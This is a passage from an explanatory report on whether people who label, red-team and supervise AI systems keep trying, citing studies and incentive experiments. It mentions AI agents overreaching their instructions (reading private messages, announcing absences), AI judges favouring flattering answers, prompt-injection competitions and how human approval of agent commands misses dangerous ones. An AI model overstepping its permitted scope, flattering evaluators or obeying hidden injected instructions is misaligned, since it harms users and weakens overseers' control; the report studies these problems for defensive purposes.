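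A developer may also use human judgements to decide whether an AI judge is good enough. *Checking the Checkers* cites work in which judges that were at least 92% accurate improved a model, while those that were at most 81% accurate left it worse than before training. If people guess on a fifth of the test cases, a judge that is right 92% of the time will match their answers on only about 84% of cases, and one that is right 81% of the time will match them on 75%. One project described earlier used 100 test cases. With that many, the margin of error is 7 or 8 points either way, so the developer could easily reject a useful judge or accept a harmful one.

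The human set protects the model only if people judge independently. Munir and colleagues cite evidence that people who check a machine's labels tend to confirm plausible ones. This is most harmful where the machine's preferences differ from people's. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges preferred the more flattering version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. People who chose for themselves could expose that bias, but if they merely approved the AI judge's choices, the bias would look like human opinion.

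## What happens when red-teamers doubt that their work matters?

Red-teamers have several reasons to doubt that their work matters, but no published study appears to have measured whether such doubts make them search less. Researchers have instead asked red-teamers about their motives and the strain of the work, and counted how often people and automated tools succeed. If discouraged red-teamers do search less, their employers will find this even harder to notice than careless labelling.

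### What a report of nothing found is worth

A red-teamer chooses where to look and when to stop, unlike a labeller, who judges the items she is given. The red-teamer can save effort by sticking to attacks she has tried before or by stopping early. If she reports finding nothing, the system may be safe or her search may have been shallow.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a chatbot has a serious flaw, and that a diligent search would find the flaw 70% of the time. If the search comes up empty, the chance that the flaw is there anyway is

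$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.3}{0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7} \approx 11\%.$$

The numerator is the chance that the flaw exists and the search missed it, and the denominator is the chance that the search finds nothing, for any reason. If a careless search that would find the flaw only 30% of the time finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists is about 23%. A developer who mistakes the careless search for a diligent one will think the remaining risk is half what it is.

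An empty report is weak evidence that the red-teamer was careless, because diligent searches come up empty 79% of the time and careless ones 91%. If half of a developer's red-teamers are careless, an empty report raises the chance that its writer is one of them only from 50% to 54%. Hiring more people is of limited help, because it takes between three and four careless searches to lower the risk as much as one diligent search, and only if each searcher looks somewhere different.

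A diligent search can differed from a careless one only in persistence. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 AI models to misbehave. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against the most resistant model to 8.5% against the least. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so later attempts were about as productive as early ones.

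If every attempt on the most resistant model had an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding, a red-teamer would need about 70 attempts for a 30% chance of at least one success and about 240 for a 70% chance. On the weakest model, 4 and 14 attempts would be enough. Giving up early therefore matters most on the models that are hardest to break, where red-teamers also get the least encouragement. Real attempts are not equally good, though, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the competition's results.

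A red-teamer who stops after a failed search hasn't necessarily lost heart, because stopping can be sensible. In the first example, a diligent search has a 21% chance of finding the flaw, but if it fails, a second search just as good has only an 8% chance.

### Why people look for flaws

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who had been trying to make language models misbehave, mostly in their own time. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. Most of the people did it out of curiosity and for fun, and many also worried about the harm the models could do. Some did it for their jobs or in the hope of getting hired, and some enjoyed the attention online.

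One red-teamer asked, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Someone who looks for flaws out of curiosity might keep going even if the developer ignored every report, but might also neglect a dull part of the system where a flaw would do more harm. People who look for flaws because they worry about harm have more reason to stop if nobody acts on what they find. A participant in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a paper about people who study red-teaming, said, "We really care about fixing vulnerabilities after red teaming."

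Inie and colleagues found their first interviewees among the people most active in online discussions, so they probably missed people who had tried red-teaming and got bored. Hardly any companies had formal red teams for language models at the time, and a hobbyist's reasons for spending an afternoon on red-teaming may not be enough to keep an employee doing it for a year.

### When success feels bad

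Red-teamers can find the work distressing even when they are sure it matters. In the summer of 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22 (*AURA*, 2024). Nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did red-teaming. Workers described intrusive thoughts, poor sleep and guilt, and they could feel worse about themselves the better they were at making a model produce harmful material.

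This makes it hard to tell from a red-teamer's effort how much she thinks her work matters. She may avoid a line of search because it upsets her, even though she believes it is the most important one. In the model of effort described earlier, her work is as valuable as before, but the effort has become more unpleasant. One interviewee liked using a ready-made list of prompts because she found it reassuring not to have thought of them herself. Such a list may spare her some distress, but it also limits the search to what its writers thought of.

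Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, link the strain of red-teaming to doubts about whether the work has an effect. Because AI systems have so many uses, there is always another harm to look for, and they suggest that this "seemingly Sisyphean task" can demoralise people. Secrecy agreements also prevent many red-teamers from discussing their findings. Pendse and colleagues argue mainly by comparison with actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators, and have no data on effort. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that researchers had done little empirical work even on the psychological effects of red-teaming.

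### Findings that nobody acts on

Some red-teamers have good evidence that their employers don't want them to find anything. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Testing often began only after developers had built the software, when fixing a serious flaw would be expensive and delay the release. One red-teamer said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the defenders (the "blue team") win. Another said his team had broken into a weather-prediction system through a flaw that the defenders couldn't fix. His managers were furious and ordered the team to stop.

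These red-teamers could see that their work had an effect, but their managers didn't want that effect. To protect her job, a red-teamer under such pressure might search less, however much she cares about the result. If she reported no problems, her report would look the same as one from a colleague who had stopped caring, or one from a thorough test of a safe system. The interviews can't show how common such pressure is, since Ren and colleagues recruited people through social networks and personal referrals.

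People who find flaws in another company's system can have trouble reporting them. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found that many AI researchers didn't know where to send a report. They also found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw, so anyone who wanted to warn them all had to fill in a separate form for each company. They conclude that flaw reporting for AI "is not working at present".

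Company policies offer little reassurance. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that 115 AI vendors had not updated their policies on reporting security flaws to cover AI flaws. These companies may still act on reports, and at least one of them, Cursor, had fixed AI flaws that its policy didn't cover. But neither study measured how often people who report flaws hear back, and someone who hears nothing can't tell whether the company fixed the flaw or ignored her report.

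Red-teamers inside companies may not find out whether their work helped either. Some of the workers Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to learn what good their work had done, but the sensitivity of the material made it difficult to find out. In later workshops with 14 people, this lack of closure was one of the six complaints that participants agreed with most. Only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, so this is mainly evidence about moderators and labellers.

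According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems at a two-day government exercise in October 2024, but the US standards agency NIST did not publish the results. The developers may have received the findings anyway, but a participant waiting for the published report could not have known that.

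Flaws can also persist after red-teamers find them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a US government summary of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, reports that some kinds of attack worked on several models. A red-teamer could help one developer fix a flaw and then find it again in another model. If the flaw came back in the next version of the same model, her situation would be a little like that of the students who watched an experimenter take their Lego figures apart.

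The comparison is imperfect because her first report may have protected users for months. If her employer still wants the flaw fixed, seeing it return could even motivate her, as news of a failed mailing motivated the callers studied by Jeworrek and colleagues.

### When automated tools find more

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, examined 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to solve puzzles on Crucible, a site run by their company, Dreadnode. In each puzzle, people try to break through an AI system's defences. People who used automation on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

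Persistence may explain part of this gap. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. Mulla and colleagues first classified sessions with 10 or fewer attempts as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, so if someone got bored and quit after five tries, the session counted as a failed manual one. People who can automate the search may also be more skilled to begin with.

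*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two more reasons to be cautious about such comparisons. Open contests mix experts with beginners, which lowers the human average, and an automated tool can make far more attempts than a person.

Whether a red-teamer is needed alongside an automated tool depends less on which of them finds more flaws than on whether she finds flaws the tool misses. Suppose the tool finds 80% of flaws and she finds 50%. If she finds half of those the tool misses, together they find 90%. If she finds none of those, the total stays at 80%. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that people often miss some effective attacks that automated methods find, but also find some that automated methods miss. A red-teamer who sees only how many flaws each finds could easily underestimate her contribution.

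The red-teamers in the older interviews were not very worried. Those who spoke to Zhang and colleagues in 2023 didn't expect automation to replace them. Ren and colleagues interviewed 15 red-teamers, 11 of whom had high hopes for automated tools but avoided relying on the available ones, which they found inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

Red-teamers now have more reason to doubt that their work matters. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system in which a person states what to test and an AI agent chooses and runs the tests. In the neighbouring field of computer security, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that advanced agents could beat most human teams in about a fifth of the time. But people could manage some challenges that were hard for the agents.

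Human red-teamers have also helped to train automated ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of its model by Shade, an automated red-teamer trained partly on techniques from the Gray Swan Arena, the site where the competitors studied by Dziemian and colleagues made their attempts. So the fear of training a replacement, common among labellers, has some basis in red-teaming too.

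### Prizes and payment per finding

Competition can keep some people searching regardless of what happens to their findings. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest on the same site, with cash prizes and live leaderboards. The later competition had a prize pool of $40,000, or about 15 cents per attempt. Few people would work for that alone, so curiosity, status or the hope of a large prize must have kept many participants going.

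But most people don't persist for long. Half of the users on Crucible made 18 attempts or fewer in total, while one made 37,698. Crucible's users also knew that every puzzle had a solution. People who test a real product don't know whether there is anything to find, so contests probably overstate how long they would keep looking.

Paying for each finding gives a red-teamer a reason to be thorough even if she doubts that anyone will fix the flaw. That reason is weaker when she is less likely to find one. Suppose a company pays $1,000 for the flaw in the earlier example. She would earn $210 on average from a diligent search and $90 from a careless one, a difference of $120. If earlier testing has cut the chance of a flaw from 30% to 3%, the difference is only $12.

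When flaws become hard to find, the developer may be about to release the system, so this is when it most needs to know that an empty report came from a thorough search. A red-teamer who cares about the system's users still has a reason to search thoroughly, but one who came for the money would earn more by looking for a weaker system.

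## Do people who supervise AI systems stop checking?

People who supervise AI agents approve nearly everything the agents ask to do, and in one large test they let through most of the dangerous commands they saw. People seem to check less as they get used to an agent, but this may partly be a sensible response to a machine that is usually right. Nobody appears to have tested whether overseers check less when they doubt that their work matters.

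### What an overseer sees

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to reorganise a company's website. The agent asks for permission before running a command, and she clicks to allow or refuse. Almost every command is harmless. Refusing one delays her work, while allowing a bad one may have no visible effect for weeks, so it is easier to approve.

She may also learn little from the prompt. Most approval prompts in real products show one line of raw code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a request to run a setup script looks routine, but anyone who approves it also approves whatever code the script contains. That paper examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer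 hundreds of prompts in a session.

Other overseers look only at the finished result. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents work, and most never chose to read the agents' reasoning. A clearer display may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people found an agent's errors faster with a redesigned interface but were more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error.

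People can also check an AI's work and still miss a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed a mistake when a test visibly failed, but when faulty code passed the automatic checks, they often missed the fault and felt highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed it, and others found evidence of the fault but misread it. More effort would have helped these people only if they had known where to direct it.

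Some lapses are deliberate, though. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one person reported knowing about the habit of not checking and called it "more of a discipline problem". Another had become more careful after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

### Recruiters with better and worse advice

If people check less because a machine is usually right, a better machine should make them check less than a worse one. Dell’Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Each read 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell’Acqua knew the right answers. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

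Some recruiters worked alone. The others had advice from an AI system that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and they knew roughly how accurate it was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback before the 32 that counted. The table adds each estimated effect to the average for recruiters without AI.

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
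|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% system spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% system. Those with the 85% system took about as long as recruiters with no AI, and clicked on about as many parts of each application. Dell'Acqua concludes that good AI makes people "fall asleep at the wheel", but the clearest result is that mediocre advice made people work longer, perhaps because they had to weigh it against their own opinion.

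The evidence that better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The gap in correct decisions was one percentage point and could easily be chance ($p$ = 0.5). The gap was larger only on the measure that took confidence into account, and there it was of borderline statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also points out that one system was described as having performed "very well" and the other "well", so the wording could have mattered as much as the percentages.

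Collins draws the opposite lesson from the experiment. Recruiters who accepted every recommendation from the 85% system would have been right 85% of the time, and by using their own judgement they brought this down to 74%. They rejected its advice in about 26% of cases, although it was wrong in only 15%. By a rough calculation, they corrected half of its mistakes but also overruled a fifth of its good advice. That doesn't look like people who had stopped thinking. (The same calculation for the 75% system implies that recruiters corrected nearly all its mistakes, which is hard to believe, so the figures for following advice may not be simple shares of matching decisions.)

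Dell’Acqua also offers a mathematical model of why better advice could do harm. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and a careful check costs her $C$ and always gives the right answer. If the AI's advice leaves her with a probability $P$ that the applicant is good, she checks only when

$$C < P < 1 - C.$$

With $C = 0.1$, she checks whenever she is less than 90% sure. If the AI system is better, she is more than 90% sure more often, so she checks fewer applications and misses any mistakes in the ones she doesn't check. The recruiter and the AI together can then make more mistakes than before, even though each of her choices was sensible.

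The result depends on how reliable a check is. The recruiters in the experiment were right only 72% of the time on their own, so a check could turn a right answer into a wrong one. The model better fits an overseer who can settle the matter by looking, for example by opening a file to see whether the agent has deleted anything.

### How often people approve, and what they miss

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone is not evidence that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of the commands were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands.

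The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts. People may read a plan more closely because their answer affects the rest of the work, whereas one command among hundreds seems to matter little. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject it because they want something different rather than because they have found a danger.

Many people admit that they don't read permission prompts closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (some gave more than one answer). One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People probably overstate their care in such surveys, so the true share of careful readers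 may be lower.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the actions that overreached. They spent 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds per decision.

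Some of these approvals may not have been lapses. Nearly nine in ten people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the overall share falls to 32%. Yet more than a third of people also let the agent read private messages, and about a fifth let it announce publicly that the user was away. They may have been more relaxed because none of their own messages or money was at stake.

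The rarity of out-of-scope requests can't fully explain why people approve them. For another 44 people in Yan's experiment, an AI system handled the actions it considered safe and left only ten for them to decide, including all seven that were out of scope. These people still approved 46% of the out-of-scope actions. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could have banned any of these, but for 81% of the rules they chose to decide each time, and they then approved two thirds of the out-of-scope actions they saw. Yan added people to this group after the original random assignment, so comparisons with it are less reliable.

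Anthropic ran a much larger test with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a practice environment. During each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published this result in a post that promotes auto mode, and did not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the test. The testers also had no projects of their own to protect. Programmers who did might refuse more often, so 13.6% is a poor guide to ordinary work. Even so, the testers were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, though not on what.

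The same figures show that a person may add little to a good automatic check. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of these, about 5%. Adding the testers to auto mode would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. An overseer who learned this could reasonably conclude that she was not needed, at least for this kind of command.

### Do people check less with experience?

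In Anthropic's test, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fading attention could explain this drop even if people found the work no less meaningful. Part of the drop may also come from differences between people, if those who clicked fastest were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Over longer periods, the evidence is less clear. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects in the first seven months of 2025. These reviewers approved the code in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. They wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers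 weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than growing trust, because people who had good reason to trust the agents would approve more code but inspect it just as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because if the agents wrote better code, reviewers would approve more of it and also find less to comment on. They had no measure of the code's quality and acknowledge that it may have improved. They also found that approval was more closely related to a reviewer's own experience than to the date, which is some evidence against better code being the explanation.

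A third of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions said they had become less careful about requests over time. But people may also change how they supervise. An Anthropic study of Claude Code found that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. New users interrupt it in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%.

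These users may have moved from approving every step to watching for trouble. But someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt, so more interruptions don't prove closer attention. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of oversight methods in which the choice of method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well they corrected them.

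### How supervising feels

If supervising a machine feels less meaningful than doing the work, an overseer has less reason to check from the start. The studies of imagined work by Sadeghian and colleagues and by Zhang and Amos, described above, suggest that supervising does feel less meaningful. An earlier study by Sadeghian and Hassenzahl, which Nikolova and colleagues also describe, found that people considered a task more significant when they imagined doing it with a human colleague instead of an AI one.

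People who actually use AI at work report smaller effects. Nikolova and colleagues cite Finnish research in which heavier users of AI were as satisfied with their jobs as other workers and slightly more engaged. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang, access to ChatGPT raised people's job satisfaction, but the effect disappeared within two weeks. These results cover every kind of AI use, and someone who likes using ChatGPT to draft letters might still dislike approving an agent's commands all day.

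AI may also take over the tasks that people most enjoy. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked 202 American workers to rate tasks they knew well from a set of 171, and used a patent-based index to estimate which tasks AI could do or greatly speed up. Workers associated the tasks AI could affect more with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the other tasks more with relationships and meeting people. A designer whose AI system produces the drafts could be left checking them. But the index measures what AI could affect, not what employers will hand over to it, and workers may keep the creative part for themselves.

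Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) used the same workers' ratings in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* to study tasks that seem pointless. The more pointless a task seemed, the more workers wanted AI to do it and the less human help they thought the AI would need. But tasks rated highly pointless included processing loan applications and reviewing legal documents, where a mistake could make someone lose a home or a court case. How pointless a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how much oversight it needs. If people supervised tasks according to these ratings, they would do the least checking on some of the tasks where mistakes do the most harm.

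All these studies measured opinions about real or imagined work. None of them measured how carefully anyone checked.

### What missed errors cost

A modest loss of attention can do a lot of harm. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. An overseer who catches 80% of harmful actions misses 2. If she becomes less careful and catches only 60%, she misses 4, so the number of harmful actions that go through has doubled. In general, if an agent takes $N$ actions, a share $p$ of them are harmful and she catches a share $q$ of those, then

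$$\text{misses} = N\,p\,(1-q).$$

The same loss of attention matters more when oversight is good. If the share of harmful actions an overseer catches falls from 95% to 75%, the overseer misses five times as many. In Anthropic's test, the share caught fell from 17% to 5%, which raised the share missed only from 83% to 95%, because the overseer was already missing most of the harmful actions.

An employer is unlikely to notice when a reviewer starts missing more harmful actions. If 1% of the actions she reviews are harmful and she never refuses a harmless one, her approval rate rises only from 99.2% to 99.4% when the share of harmful actions she catches falls from 80% to 60%. To detect the change, the employer would have to plant harmful actions and count how many she stops.

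Even the more careful overseer isn't enough when a single harmful action would be a disaster. If she has an independent 80% chance of catching each of ten harmful actions, she has about an 11% chance of catching them all. With a 60% chance of catching each, that falls to less than 1%.

### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include systems for screening job applicants and judging whether people can repay a loan. Companies that build such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, notice when it goes wrong, stay aware of automation bias, and overrule or stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training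 and authority, and support them.

These rules mostly concern what an overseer is able to do. Article 14 doesn't set a share of errors that she has to catch, and the duties fall on companies. They affect her only through her employer, who can show more easily that somebody approved each decision than that somebody thought about it. In the model of effort described earlier, a legal duty raises the reward for care only if someone can tell careful from careless approval. Telling her about automation bias may not do much either, since urging people to pay attention had no effect in the early experiments on monitoring.

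A legal duty could even make the work feel more pointless. Ghia and colleagues measured pointlessness partly with the statement "I perform this task only to satisfy bureaucracy or appearances". An overseer who thinks her employer hired her only to comply with the law might well agree.

The law could help more by giving her the power to stop a loan decision. Her check would then affect the result, and she would have a reason to make it even when no one is watching. The Act also has a stricter rule for systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. Separate checks should reduce the temptation to rely on a colleague. Cymek found no sign of loafing when second inspectors couldn't see the first inspectors' marks.

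### When less checking makes sense

Checking takes time that an overseer could spend on other work. An overseer who takes 8 seconds per decision, as Yan's participants did, would need about 2.2 hours to review 1,000 actions, which would cost $133 if she earns $60 an hour. If 10 of those actions are harmful and she catches 8, her employer pays about $17 for each one she stops. If she catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the cost rises to about $98 each. If only one of the 1,000 actions were harmful, both costs would be ten times as high.

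Paying $98 to stop an agent is worthwhile if it was about to delete a customer database, but not if it was about to overwrite a temporary file. An overseer should therefore check some kinds of action closely and let others through. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they already looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain wider access. Anthropic, which wants its users to approve fewer actions by hand, still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

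This argument for checking less assumes that the person who saves the time also suffers the consequences of the mistakes. A programmer who approves a command without reading it finishes sooner, but if the command exposes customers' data, the customers bear most of the harm. Skipping the check may therefore make sense for her, even when checking would be clearly better overall once the harm to customers is counted.

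It also assumes that the machine will stay as reliable as it has been. Like the robot that inspected circuit boards, an agent can have a perfect record and then fail, such as when its developer updates it or someone gives it an unusual task. An attacker can also make a reliable agent do something harmful by hiding instructions in a web page, and has good reason to choose an action that the overseer will approve out of habit.

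Finally, an overseer usually judges how reliable an agent is by the mistakes she notices. If 10 actions in 1,000 are harmful and she catches 13.6% of them, she will notice one or two, and the agent will seem about seven times safer than it is. She would then seem to have good reason to check even less, and if she did, she would notice even fewer mistakes.

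## What brings effort back?

Purpose, recognition and pay have all raised effort in experiments, but none works best every time. Breaks, clearer instructions and planted test items address other causes of poor work, so an employer first needs to know why people are trying less. Almost all the evidence comes from people who don't give feedback to AI systems.

### Purpose and pay on the same task

Most experiments test one or two motives, and their tasks differ so much that their results are hard to compare. *What Motivates Effort?* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) avoided this problem by giving 9,861 Mechanical Turk workers the same job. For ten minutes, they pressed the "a" and "b" keys in turn as fast as they could, scoring a point for each pair of presses. Everyone received $1. Each of the 18 groups of workers read a different paragraph about what their score would bring. The table shows nine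 of the groups, with the cost of any bonus or donation for someone with an average score.

| What the group read | Average score | Gain over no bonus | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your score won't affect your pay | 1,521 | – | – |
| You get 40 cents, whatever you score | 1,602 | 5% | 40 cents |
| Please try as hard as you can | 1,740 | 14% | nothing |
| Many people scored over 2,000 | 1,848 | 21% | nothing |
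| You get 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 | 24% | under 2 cents |
| The Red Cross gets 1 cent per 100 points | 1,907 | 25% | 19 cents |
| The Red Cross gets 10 cents per 100 points | 1,918 | 26% | $1.92 |
| You get 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 | 33% | 20 cents |
| You get 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 | 43% | $2.17 |

DellaVigna and Pope describe the request to try hard as a test of task significance, and it raised scores less than a bonus of a cent or two. But the request gave people hardly any purpose, because it said only that the researchers were interested in how fast people press the keys. The Red Cross groups are a better test, because their effort earned money for a charity. They did about as well as people with the tiny bonus, but clearly worse than people who kept the cent per 100 points for themselves.

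Multiplying the donation by ten made almost no difference, though the 208 academics who forecast the results had expected it to add about 100 points. Under the model of effort described earlier, someone who cares about a result should try harder when her work contributes more to it. The participants seem to have cared much more about whether they helped than about how much.

The effect of the 40-cent gift fits the model better. People received the gift regardless of their score, and it raised scores by only 5%, although it cost twice as much as paying a cent per 100 points.

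Pressing keys takes speed and stamina but no judgement. A rater paid more for each comparison might read less of each answer, so the ranking in the table may not hold for raters.

### Combining purpose with money and recognition

Purpose raised effort more than pay did in an experiment in Hangzhou, China. Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2017) conclude in *The effects of financial and recognition incentives across work contexts* that money raises effort whether or not the work has a purpose, while purpose and recognition can substitute for each other. An earlier version, *Knowing that You Matter, Matters!* (2014), describes the experiment in detail.

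The researchers paid 413 students 50 yuan (about $8) to spend two hours typing survey answers into a database. Some learned that a research team needed the data to start its analysis. Others learned that the data was already in the database, but that one researcher insisted on entering it again. The assistant who told them this acted as if the job made no sense. Among the students given each explanation, some also earned 1 yuan per survey completed, and others knew that whoever entered the most in their small group would receive a smiley button in front of the rest.

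| Average number of answers entered | Pointless task | Useful task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay only | 1,598 | 1,844 |
| Fixed pay and 1 yuan per survey | 1,736 | 1,941 |
| Fixed pay and a chance of the button | 1,889 | 1,853 |

With fixed pay, students with a useful task entered 15% more answers than those with a pointless one. The extra yuan raised output by 9% on the pointless task and 5% on the useful one, but the difference between the gains could easily be due to chance.

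Giving the task a purpose also cost less than paying by the survey. When the task seemed pointless, each completed 151-question survey cost about 4.7 yuan in wages. Giving the task a purpose lowered this to 4.1 yuan, while paying by the survey raised it to 5.3 because the employer also paid extra for surveys that students would have completed anyway.

The button raised output by 18% on the pointless task and had no effect on the useful one. Kosfeld and colleagues suggest that purpose and recognition both let people feel good about themselves or look good to others, so someone who already has one gains little from the other. This could also explain why the food bank volunteers who cared most about the cause spent about as long writing when a machine judged them as when a person did.

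Recognition might therefore help when an employer can't offer a purpose, but a prize like the button may not suit labelling. The button went to whoever typed the most, and the winner received it in front of colleagues. A labeller who works alone at home has no colleagues watching, and a prize for volume would encourage her to rush.

The experiment may also exaggerate how much an employer can gain by explaining a purpose. Every group heard something about how the data would be used, so part of the 15% gap may come from the assistant who made the job seem absurd. Chandler and Kapelner's cell-labelling experiment did include a group that was told nothing, and a stated purpose still brought in more work.

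### Does purpose make people more careful?

A developer who needs reliable judgements cares about accuracy as well as volume. Kosfeld and colleagues found no systematic difference in mistakes between their groups, but two thirds of the students got fewer than 1% of answers wrong, so there was little room for improvement.

Earlier research had found that higher pay makes crowdworkers more willing to accept a task, or faster at it, but doesn't improve the quality of their work. *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance* (Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues, 2011) tested whether presenting a task as a way of helping others could improve quality. The results on Mechanical Turk suggest that it can, and that pay and a helpful purpose strengthen each other.

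In the cell-labelling experiment, telling people the purpose of the work improved their accuracy only slightly. Together, these results give an employer good reason to expect that people who know the purpose of their work will do more of it, but weaker reason to expect that they will do it more carefully. The results also suggest that paying people doesn't weaken their wish to help.

A good cause can also backfire. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, the economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 3,000 workers and told some of them about the employer's charitable giving. About 20% more workers cheated on their main task when they were told about the giving. List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to behave worse elsewhere.

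An employer's donations to charity don't make its workers' labels more useful. If it wants careful labels, it has better reason to explain what they are for than to advertise its donations.

### Do the effects last in real jobs?

The best-known evidence comes from *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance* (Grant, Campbell and colleagues, 2007), a study of 39 paid callers at a university fundraising call centre. Some of the money they raised went to scholarships, but the callers did not normally meet the students who received them. Seventeen callers read a letter from one of these students for five minutes and then asked him questions for another five. Twelve read the same letter and discussed it among themselves, and ten carried on as usual.

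A month later, the callers who had met the student spent 142% more time on the phone in a week than before and raised 171% more money. The callers who had only read his letter showed no reliable change.

These results are weak grounds for expecting such large gains elsewhere. The callers who met the student were those working when he was free, and each measurement covered only one week. The before-and-after comparison of phone time included only eight of the twelve letter readers. Callers who had no contact with the student also seem to have spent more time on the phone than before, though this increase just missed statistical significance.

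In *Employees Without a Cause* (2008), Grant reports a similar result. A month after meeting a student with a fellowship, callers won more pledges and money, while a comparison group did not change. This was a quasi-experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *The significance of task significance* (2008) reports three further experiments that also found benefits, including more dedication among lifeguards. In one, the effect depended on how conscientious people were and how much they valued helping others.

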